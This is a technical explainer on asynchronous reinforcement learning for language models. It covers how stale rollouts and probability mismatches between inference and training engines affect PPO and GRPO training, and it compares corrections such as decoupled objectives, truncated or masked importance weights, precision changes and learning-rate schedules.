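Interrupting responses to load new weights made generation 12% faster for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% faster for a 7-billion-parameter model than waiting for the longest response to finish. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design in which each generator instead finishes its current minibatch before loading new weights. This avoids mixing weight versions within a response and recomputing caches, and the system uses unmodified GRPO at the small lags measured in the paper.

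### One ratio for correction, another for the clip

With stale data, it's no longer obvious which policy should serve as PPO's old policy. The behaviour policy generated the tokens, but the trainer has since moved on to newer weights. As described earlier, Hilton and colleagues used different policies for the correction and for the limit on movement. They derived their objective by rewriting PPO's clipped objective for one token so that the two uses of the old policy become visible:

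$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\Big(\pi_\theta \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}\big(\pi_\theta,\,(1-\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}},\,(1+\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\hat{A}_t\Big).$$

All probabilities here are those of token $a_t$ in its context. The $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in front makes the correction, so it becomes the behaviour policy, $\pi_{\text{behav}}$. The other two set the clipping interval, so they become a recent policy, which Hilton and colleagues call the proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Substituting both and taking $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ out of the minimum gives the decoupled objective:

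$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\Big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The first ratio corrects for the difference between the behaviour policy and the proximal policy, and stays fixed during the update phase. The second measures how far the current policy has moved from the proximal policy, and the objective clips only this ratio. When the second ratio is inside the clipping interval, the product of the two is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, the full correction for that token. If the behaviour and proximal policies are the same, the first ratio is 1 and the objective is ordinary PPO.

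Suppose a token has a positive advantage, the behaviour policy gave it a probability of 0.20, and later updates raised that probability to 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the choices have these effects at the start of the update phase.

| Policy used for correction and clip | Weight on the token's gradient | Probability at which the clip stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy for both | 0 | 0.24 |
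| Recent policy for both | 1 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour policy for correction, recent policy for clip | 1.25 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the token's probability ratio is already outside the interval before the first step, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. Tokens like this are common when the data is old.

When a token's probability ratio is outside the clipping interval, PPO keeps the token's gradient only if it moves the token's probability back towards its value under the behaviour policy. This holds the policy near where it started the current update phase if the data is fresh, but pulls it back towards an older version that training has already improved on if the data is stale.

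Using the recent policy for both purposes avoids pulling the model back toward an older policy, but it also removes the correction for old responses, so the program treats them as if the recent policy had written them.

Hilton and colleagues tested all three choices on the Procgen video games by holding data back for a fixed number of iterations. Using the recent policy for both made training highly unstable even at small lags. Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning at small lags, although the extra restraint helped when the data was very old. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, or 192 optimizer steps at their default of 24 steps per iteration. The networks were small and the task was not text generation, so this number may not carry over to language models.

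AReaL uses the weights at the start of each training step as the proximal policy. This requires one extra forward pass over each batch to compute the token probabilities under those weights. Fu and colleagues found the moving average of weights used by Hilton and colleagues too computationally demanding for large reasoning models.

The formula doesn't limit the first ratio, so a token that was rare under the behaviour policy but is common now can get a very large weight. Hilton and colleagues capped the full ratio at 100 in their tests. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models are trained with GRPO or REINFORCE on very stale responses, a few responses dominate the update. Huang and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, commonly calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A hundred responses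 with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, it drops to about 8.5. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when this number falls and change the baseline used to compute advantages. They report stable training on mathematics and general reasoning with data 128 steps old.

### Evidence that a limited lag does little harm

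Fu and colleagues varied the maximum allowed lag while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems with automatically checked answers. The table shows percentage scores on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and on the easier MATH500 after 250 training steps.

| Largest lag | AIME, ordinary PPO | AIME, decoupled | MATH500, ordinary PPO | MATH500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
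| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

A lag of one version did almost no harm, even with ordinary PPO. From a lag of 4 on, the decoupled objective did better than ordinary PPO on both tests, and it stayed within about a point of synchronous training up to a lag of 8. With no limit on lag, its AIME score fell by about five points, so a limit is still needed with the decoupled objective.

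The ordinary PPO run with a lag of 4 ended below the model's starting AIME score of 29.3, while the runs with larger lags didn't. Each entry in the table comes from a single run with the same random seed, so the low score probably reflects one bad run rather than a special property of that lag. For the same reason, differences of a point or two between entries are weak evidence.

Fu and colleagues found that asynchronous training was much faster than both a synchronous version of their own system and the verl library. They allowed a lag of up to 8 for mathematics and 4 for coding, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

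| Model and task | Score, synchronous AReaL | Score, asynchronous | Hours, verl | Hours, synchronous AReaL | Hours, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 42.0 | 42.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 |
| 7B, mathematics | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| 14B, coding | 56.7 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 |
| 32B, coding | 61.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.77 times was measured on the smallest model, against the synchronous version of AReaL. verl was faster than that version in every case, and AReaL's speedup over verl ranges from 1.5 to 2.3 times. The scores hardly differ from those of synchronous training.

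Lambert also says that slight staleness is usually fine. Kim and colleagues let some responses in a GRPO batch be up to four steps older than the rest, and their method still matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy with no more rollouts. They also changed which prompts received the most responses, so this isn't a test of lag alone.

There is less evidence from training with learned preference rewards. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this setting. Fu and colleagues cite it as showing that staleness can worsen learning in RLHF too, and count it among the systems that work with short responses and keep the data only one or two versions old. This study supports a modest overlap more than the lags of 8 or 16 in the reasoning experiments.

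### Evidence that lag slows or breaks training

Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with checked answers, using a form of GRPO. They used only responses from model versions within a set limit of the current one. Over the first 400 steps, larger limits slowed early learning, with the greatest delay at a limit of 8 versions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 followed a similar pattern. They present these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

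Their setup used the log-probabilities recorded during generation as the denominator of the ratio, with no separate proximal policy, so the behaviour policy served for both the correction and the clip. The same choice slowed learning in the video games, so part of the delay may come from the objective rather than the old data.

A longer comparison used each method's best average score over six mathematics benchmarks within 300 steps. The second column gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving a problem.

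| Method | 8B model, single response | 4B model, with code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Asynchronous, discarding the stalest responses | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

Discarding surplus responses recovered most or all of the loss, and discounting the generation part helped further. Since PACE leaves the training objective unchanged, these results suggest that much of the harm came from the backlog in the buffer, which a run can avoid while still overlapping generation and updates. On six GPUs, a training step took 97 seconds when synchronous, 26 when plain asynchronous and 28 with PACE. Overlapping two phases can at most halve the time, so much of this gain must come from not waiting for the longest responses.

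Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, saw more serious failures when they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary GRPO at fixed lags. Synchronous training remained stable, but reward and accuracy collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8, around step 150 with a lag of 16, and around step 130 with a lag of 32. None of the three lagged runs recovered.

To find the cause, they compared the directions of successive gradients. In synchronous training, each gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one before it. In the asynchronous runs, successive gradients became strongly aligned well before the reward fell. This alignment began at about step 80 in the run with a lag of 16.

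A delay could cause this. Suppose, for example, that the reward favours answers of about 100 tokens and the policy writes 150. The first update shortens the answers slightly, and in a synchronous run the next batch reflects that change. With a lag of 16, the trainer first receives 16 more batches generated by policies from before the update, and each batch pushes towards shorter answers. By the time shorter answers arrive, the policy may have gone well below 100 tokens. The probability ratios only partly correct for the lag, since PPO and GRPO don't correct for changes in how often each prefix occurs.

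Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), which measures the cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one. If the absolute value of the similarity is below a lower threshold, the update goes ahead as usual. If it is above an upper threshold, GAC skips the update. Between the two thresholds, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one. For example, with a lower threshold of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4, it would keep a quarter of that part and leave the rest of the gradient unchanged.

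The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. All columns except the first use a lag of 16. The third column shows the better score from M2PO and BAPO, two earlier methods for stale data.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Ordinary GRPO | Better earlier method | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
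| Qwen3, 8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

Ordinary GRPO lost between 3.5 and 7.4 points at this lag, and GAC recovered almost all of them. On the largest model, GAC scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. The pattern is the same for all four models, which makes it more convincing than a result from one model. But Xu and colleagues tested only mathematical reasoning and didn't compare GAC with the decoupled objective.

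### When overlapping is worth it

These results conflict less than they appear to. The large losses come mostly from runs that kept the ordinary objective, put no effective limit on the backlog, or both. Runs with a limit and a suitable correction came close to synchronous training. It is still unclear which correction is needed. If the only problem were that the policy is held near an old version, a larger lag should mainly slow learning. In the video games, holding it there did add stability when the data was very old. But the GRPO runs collapsed sooner as the lag grew, so repeated updates in the same direction probably matter too. The decoupled objective wasn't designed to prevent those, although it worked well in AReaL up to a lag of 8.

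Speed also has to be weighed against how much the policy learns from each update. In the example with 60 and 40 seconds, an overlapped run completes an iteration in 60% of the time, so it learns faster as long as the policy learns more than 60% as much from an update on stale data as from one on fresh data. With the six-GPU timings of 26 and 97 seconds, the threshold is only 27%. At that ratio, a run can learn much less per update and still learn faster overall, but no speedup makes up for a collapse or a lower final score.

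Asynchronous training suits runs whose responses are long and vary widely in length, because alternating between generation and updates wastes the most time there. It also suits large clusters, where adding GPUs no longer makes a single batch much faster. An asynchronous run should limit how far the generating policy lags behind the one being trained, keep the buffer small and use an objective designed for stale data.

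Alternating between generation and updates works better when responses are short and similar in length, or when a few GPUs can serve both phases efficiently. Fu and colleagues found that the advantage of running both phases at once could shrink with shorter responses, because generation couldn't keep up with training. Alternation is also safer when the policy changes a lot between versions, for example with a high learning rate or several update epochs per batch. A batch one version old may then be further from the current policy than a batch eight versions old in a run with small updates.

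Ordinary RLHF usually has shorter responses than the reasoning runs, so it benefits less from a large lag. If generation and training already use separate GPUs, running generation one version behind training removes most of the idle time and seems to carry little risk. Larger lags with a learned reward and a value model would need separate testing, since nearly all the detailed measurements here come from runs with rewards based on checking answers, and most of them from GRPO.

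## When the generating and training software disagree about probabilities

A loop that strictly alternates between its two phases can still train on off-policy data. Most large runs generate responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines often assign different probabilities to the same token, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch. Unlike staleness, this mismatch remains even when both engines have the newest weights.

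### Where the gaps come from

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU programs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but a language model repeats such sums in every layer.

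The two engines add numbers in different orders partly because the inference engine produces one token at a time using a KV cache, while the training engine processes the whole text at once. Each also has its own kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. Even the same kernel may divide a sum differently when the batch size changes or the model is split across a different number of GPUs. Some runs widen the gap further by quantizing the generating copy, which means storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits to speed up generation.

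The inference and training engines give most tokens nearly the same probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They agree closely at most positions, but at one the inference engine ranks the word "that" first and the training engine ranks a colon and a line break first. During training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

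The gaps are much larger in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the router select a different expert, which noticeably changes the input to later layers. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the engines' log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. The share of gaps above 0.5 was 0.003% in an ordinary (dense) model and 9.9% in a mixture-of-experts model, where the largest gap was over 10. The two engines activated different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers.

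### Two ratios for one token

Yu and colleagues separate the effect of training from the effect of the software. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the inference engine gave a token when it generated it, and $p_t$ the probability that the training engine gives the same token under the same old weights. The update ratio and the mismatch ratio are

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid h_t;\theta)}{p_t}, \qquad k_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

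where $y_t$ is the token, $h_t$ the text before it and $\theta$ the current weights. The update ratio is PPO's usual probability ratio, with both probabilities taken from the training engine. The mismatch ratio compares the two engines and stays fixed during the update phase. Their product is the token's current probability in the training engine divided by the probability with which the inference engine sampled it.

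One way to get the "old" log-probabilities is to recompute them with the training engine, which takes an extra forward pass. The ratio in the loss is then $\rho_t$, so clipping is correctly based on how far the policy has moved. But the generation engine sampled the responses, and the loss doesn't correct for the mismatch between its probabilities and the training engine's.

The program can instead keep the log-probabilities that the inference engine reported. The ratio is then $k_t\rho_t$, which accounts for how the token was really sampled. The clip, however, now responds to software differences as well as training, and a token can be outside the interval before the first step. It can also store both sets and use the mismatch ratio as a separate weight:

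$$k_t \min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

This has the same form as the decoupled objective for stale data. Like PPO's own ratio, it doesn't correct for the difference in how often each engine would produce the text before the token.

Suppose the inference engine gives a sampled token a probability of 0.40 and the training engine gives it 0.01. The mismatch ratio is then 0.025. If the probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 40. The table shows the weight on each token's gradient at the first optimizer step, with a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2.

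| Stored as "old" | Ratio 0.025, positive advantage | Ratio 0.025, negative advantage | Ratio 40, positive advantage | Ratio 40, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engine's values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inference engine's values | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both, exact weight | 0.025 | 0.025 | 40 | 40 |
| Both, weight capped at 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 2 | 2 |

The weight of 1 in the first row is too high for a token with a mismatch ratio of 0.025. In 100 samples from the same context, the inference engine would produce the token about 40 times and the training engine about once, so the policy trains on it 40 times as often as it should.

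This pushes the policy even when no token is better than another. If every choice at a position has an advantage of 1, the correct average update is zero, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. When the inference engine samples the tokens, the average push on a token's raw score is instead $q_t - p_t$, or 0.39 in the example. Following earlier work, Li, Zhou and Lan (a different team from the Li and colleagues cited earlier) call this push the drift in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The drift moves the training engine's probabilities towards the inference engine's where the response is going well, and away from them where it is going badly.

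*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and audio, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine but as low as about 0.01 in the training engine. For the other tokens in the same response, the two engines' probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. A few tokens with these large gaps, or even one, often preceded a collapse in which entropy and gradients surged and the reward fell.

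### Small gaps over a long response

The per-token mismatch ratios multiply over a whole response. The table below assumes that the two engines' log-probabilities differ by 0.01 at every token. The second column gives the factor by which the response's probability differs if all the differences have the same sign, and the third gives a typical factor if the signs are random.

| Response length | All gaps in one direction | Random directions |
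|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 1.7 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 | 1.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | more than $10^{34}$ | 2.4 |

Real responses fall between these extremes. The gaps can't cancel completely on average, because a sampled token tends to be more probable in the engine that sampled it.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the resulting error in the policy gradient when each reward is 0 or 1. If the engines' distributions differ by a TV divergence of at most $\Delta$ at any position, and each token's log-probability gradient has norm at most $B$, the error is at most $2B\Delta T^2$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Tripling the response length makes the bound nine times as large. Like the similar bound for policy updates, it describes a worst case.

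A large total gap may do little harm. Li and colleagues generated responses with an 8-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On long responses, the gaps added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. But after a correction at each token, the remaining error in the gradient was no larger than its ordinary random noise. The effect on training depends on whether the gaps push the gradient in a consistent direction, which their sum doesn't show.

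### Evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse

The clearest test uses VeXact, an inference engine built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*. Its probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. They made one update per batch, so the mismatch between engines was the only source of off-policy data in the vLLM run.

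The vLLM run improved at first, then got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The run with VeXact kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.75 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.53. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

The same researchers then trained the dense model with GRPO, using four minibatches per batch, to compare the two choices of stored log-probabilities. With VeXact, where the choice makes no difference, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed log-probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered and later dropped almost to zero. With vLLM's log-probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

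It's less clear why the run with the inference engine's log-probabilities failed. The researchers suggest that the gradient improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but some of that improvement is lost when the inference engine uses the weights. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none under VeXact. The absence of any under VeXact is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one can move another the wrong way. The test covered only the first ten training steps, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

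The usual monitoring can miss a disagreement between the training and inference engines. In the run with recomputed log-probabilities, the approximate KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in that estimate came from the training engine, so it couldn't detect the disagreement. Checking the ratios before the first step would have missed it for the same reason. Storing the log-probabilities from both engines makes the disagreement visible, even if the loss uses only one set.

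### Truncated and masked importance weights

Using $k_t$ as a weight corrects the sampling of each token, but a few very large values can dominate a batch. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of its variance. Programs therefore limit the weight in one of two ways:

- **Truncation** replaces $k_t$ with $\min(k_t, C)$, where the cap $C$ is often 2. The token still contributes, but less than an exact correction would require.
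- **Masking** sets the weight to zero when $k_t$ is outside a chosen interval, which removes the token from the update.

Either rule can also use the product of the ratios over a response, in which case it scales down or discards the whole response.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models, which they trained with GRPO on school-level word problems. Each score is a percentage averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

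| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Confidence-dependent cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Masking and the confidence-dependent cap clearly helped the first model. The differences on the other two were small, often no larger than the variation between training runs. None of the uncorrected averages fell below the starting model's, so this mainly compares final accuracy, not how well each method prevents collapse.

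The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method. It relies on an identity that splits the mismatch ratio into the token's probability and the difference $d_t$ between the engines' log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$):

$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{d_t}.$$

If the two engines' log-odds for a token differ by 1, the ratio of their probabilities is 2.5 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.09 for one with a probability of 0.95. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore reduce the rare token's weight but not the common one's, even though the log-odds difference is the same for both. One method instead caps the ratio at $1 + 2.3\,(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the token's probability. This gives a cap of 3.07 for the rare token and about 1.12 for the common one.

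The level of a fixed cap also matters. Lowering it from 2 to 1.13 cut the first model's average from 31.4% to 8.9%. Raising small weights also hurts performance. When Yu and colleagues added a lower limit of $(1+p_t)/2$ to their own method, the average fell from 34.8% to 6.0%. That limit would have raised the weight of the example token from 0.025 to about 0.5.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether these weights prevent collapse. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, truncating token weights and rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch gave results close to those with VeXact. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with RLOO, a critic-free method that compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Without a correction, training collapsed at around step 300. Truncating token weights at 2 prevented the collapse,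 but most other versions, including masking, only delayed it, and the eventual collapse was more severe.

In *LongCat-Next*, even truncation delayed the collapse by only a few steps, possibly because it corrects each token separately. The example token's mismatch ratio of 0.025 already reduces its gradient almost to nothing, and a cap on large weights has no effect on it. But the response continues from that token, and text that follows an unlikely token may be poor or garbled. Correcting each token separately leaves that text in the batch at nearly full weight.

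Averaging the mismatch over a response can also hide such a token, because a gap of 3.7 in log-probability adds less than 0.004 to the average over 1,000 tokens. *LongCat-Next* therefore filters on the absolute difference between the two probabilities at each token, $|q_t - p_t|$, which is also the size of the drift on that token's score. The report says this kept the noisy data out of training, but doesn't compare final scores with and without the filter.

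Li and colleagues tested score centering, a way to remove the drift directly by subtracting the average push that the inference engine's sampling would cause at each position. This average is estimated from the engine's 128 most likely tokens at that position. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle with automatically checked answers, and generated the responses in 8-bit precision. Without a correction, the model solved 26.4% of test puzzles. It solved 26.2% with PPO's clip (using recomputed log-probabilities and no critic), 43.2% with truncated weights, and 46.5% with score centering, the same as when trained without quantized generation. The runs were too short to show whether score centering prevents a collapse hundreds of steps later.

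### Making the two engines agree

A program can also reduce the mismatch instead of correcting for it. For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. In the 24-layer model that Yu and colleagues measured, each token uses four experts per layer, so routing replay stores 96 expert indices per token.

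Their measurements suggest that replay would remove only part of the gap. Where the engines already agreed on every expert, 4.5% of the log-probability gaps exceeded 0.5, compared with 18.5% where they disagreed in at least seven layers and 0.003% in the dense model. Earlier routing differences in the same response may explain some of the remaining gap, because their effects carry over to later tokens. Yu and colleagues did not test replay, so they can't say how much it would improve training.

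Another option is a more precise number format. FP16 uses 16 bits like BF16 but gives three more of them to the fraction, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. Several earlier papers reported more stable training with FP16, but later results are less encouraging. It did not change the average for Yu and colleagues' first model and barely changed it for the others, and Zhang and colleagues' run collapsed with FP16 much as it had with BF16. FP16 also covers a much narrower range of magnitudes, so very small gradients can round to zero. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got invalid gradients in *QaRL* when they stored the training weights in FP16, but not with BF16.

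Gu and colleagues instead lowered the precision of training to match quantized generation. The training engine keeps a BF16 copy of the weights for the optimizer, but quantizes them for each forward pass and does the same low-bit arithmetic as the inference engine. In mathematics training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, quantizing only generation gave an average score of 45.7, and the full method gave 51.2. Ordinary BF16 training reached 52.1, but the full method trained 1.3 times as fast. The method also includes a new clipping rule that discards responses with extreme ratios, so matched arithmetic may not account for the whole improvement.

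VeXact goes further and makes the probabilities identical by using the same model code and kernels for both phases. The kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This gives up some of the optimizations that make inference engines fast. According to Gu and colleagues, exact agreement makes computation take about twice as long on average. If generation takes 65% of an iteration and only generation slows down by that factor, the iteration takes 65% longer. Exact agreement also requires special kernels when the engines split the model differently across GPUs. It is easier to justify for finding the cause of a failed run than for every run.

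### A smaller learning rate

Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate instead of the software. Lowering it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small and training stable, but the model learned more slowly. They then designed a schedule that starts at the higher rate, halves it at regular intervals and stops lowering it at a tenth of its initial value.

They chose the interval from the length of the responses. In both models they tested, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 well before the collapse. The jump came at around step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Halving the rate every 204 steps worked best for the smaller model, and every 160 steps for the larger. For the smaller model, an interval of 125 steps also worked, but 250 only postponed the collapse. They recommend an interval of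 about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps, but they derived this rule from the same two models, so it needs testing on others.

The schedule also stabilized the runs that had failed with masked weights and with FP16, and it raised accuracy when combined with truncation. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a standard inequality for gradient steps. If $g$ is the true gradient, $b$ the systematic error in its estimate, $v$ the variance of the random error and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, a step with learning rate $\eta$ improves the expected reward by at least

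$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g\rVert^2 + g\cdot b\big) - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\lVert g+b\rVert^2 + v\big)$$

on average. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces the useful progress, $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, to a tenth, but reduces the penalty in the second term to a hundredth. A smaller rate is therefore good protection against random noise. It doesn't help as much with systematic error, because the term $\eta\, g\cdot b$ shrinks only as fast as the progress does. If the mismatch consistently pushes the policy in the wrong direction, smaller steps only take it there more slowly.

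### Numerical error or optimization problem?

Researchers disagree about what causes the collapses. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* identifies numerical error as a cause in its own right, because removing it kept training stable with the other settings unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call the mismatch an optimization problem. In their runs, it grew as gradients became noisier, and smaller update steps limited it even though the engines still rounded differently. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

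Li and colleagues found no such growth. In their quantized runs, the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 per token, while the gap due to stale weights grew steadily. However, their runs lasted 40 steps and were designed to avoid collapse, whereas the mismatch in Zhang and colleagues' first run rose at around step 300.

Part of the growth in mismatch that Zhang and colleagues saw may come from how they define it. Their measure compares the total log-probability of each response in the two engines, so it can rise as responses get longer even if the gap per token stays the same. Longer responses can't explain all of the growth, because the length jumped about 200 steps before the mismatch rose.

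The two explanations are compatible. Rounding error may start the problem, while the size of the updates determines whether it grows into a collapse. One could test this directly by training a model with identical engines for generation and training, and regularly scoring its responses with an ordinary inference engine as well. If the gap between the ordinary engine's probabilities and the training engine's grew even though it played no part in training, the weights must have become more sensitive to rounding. None of these papers reports such a test. The VeXact experiments are the stronger evidence about cause because they remove only the mismatch. A lower learning rate changes how the whole policy develops, so its success doesn't show that the mismatch was originally an optimization problem.

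### The mismatch in RLHF with a learned reward

Almost all of these experiments used reasoning tasks with checked answers and algorithms without a critic. The mismatch may matter less in ordinary RLHF, where responses are shorter and gaps accumulate over fewer tokens. A dense policy would also have smaller gaps at each token. However, none of these papers measured the mismatch with a learned reward and a value model.

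In PPO-based RLHF, the mismatch can also distort the reward, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model uses the stored log-probabilities. If those come from the inference engine while the training engine scores the reference model, the penalty includes the difference between the two engines. In the first iteration, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty should be zero. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the example token, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01, would instead lose 0.05 × 3.7, or about 0.18 points. A summed gap of 8.9 could reduce a whole response's reward by about 0.45 points. Computing both log-probabilities in the training engine avoids this, and the program can still keep the inference engine's values for the mismatch ratio.
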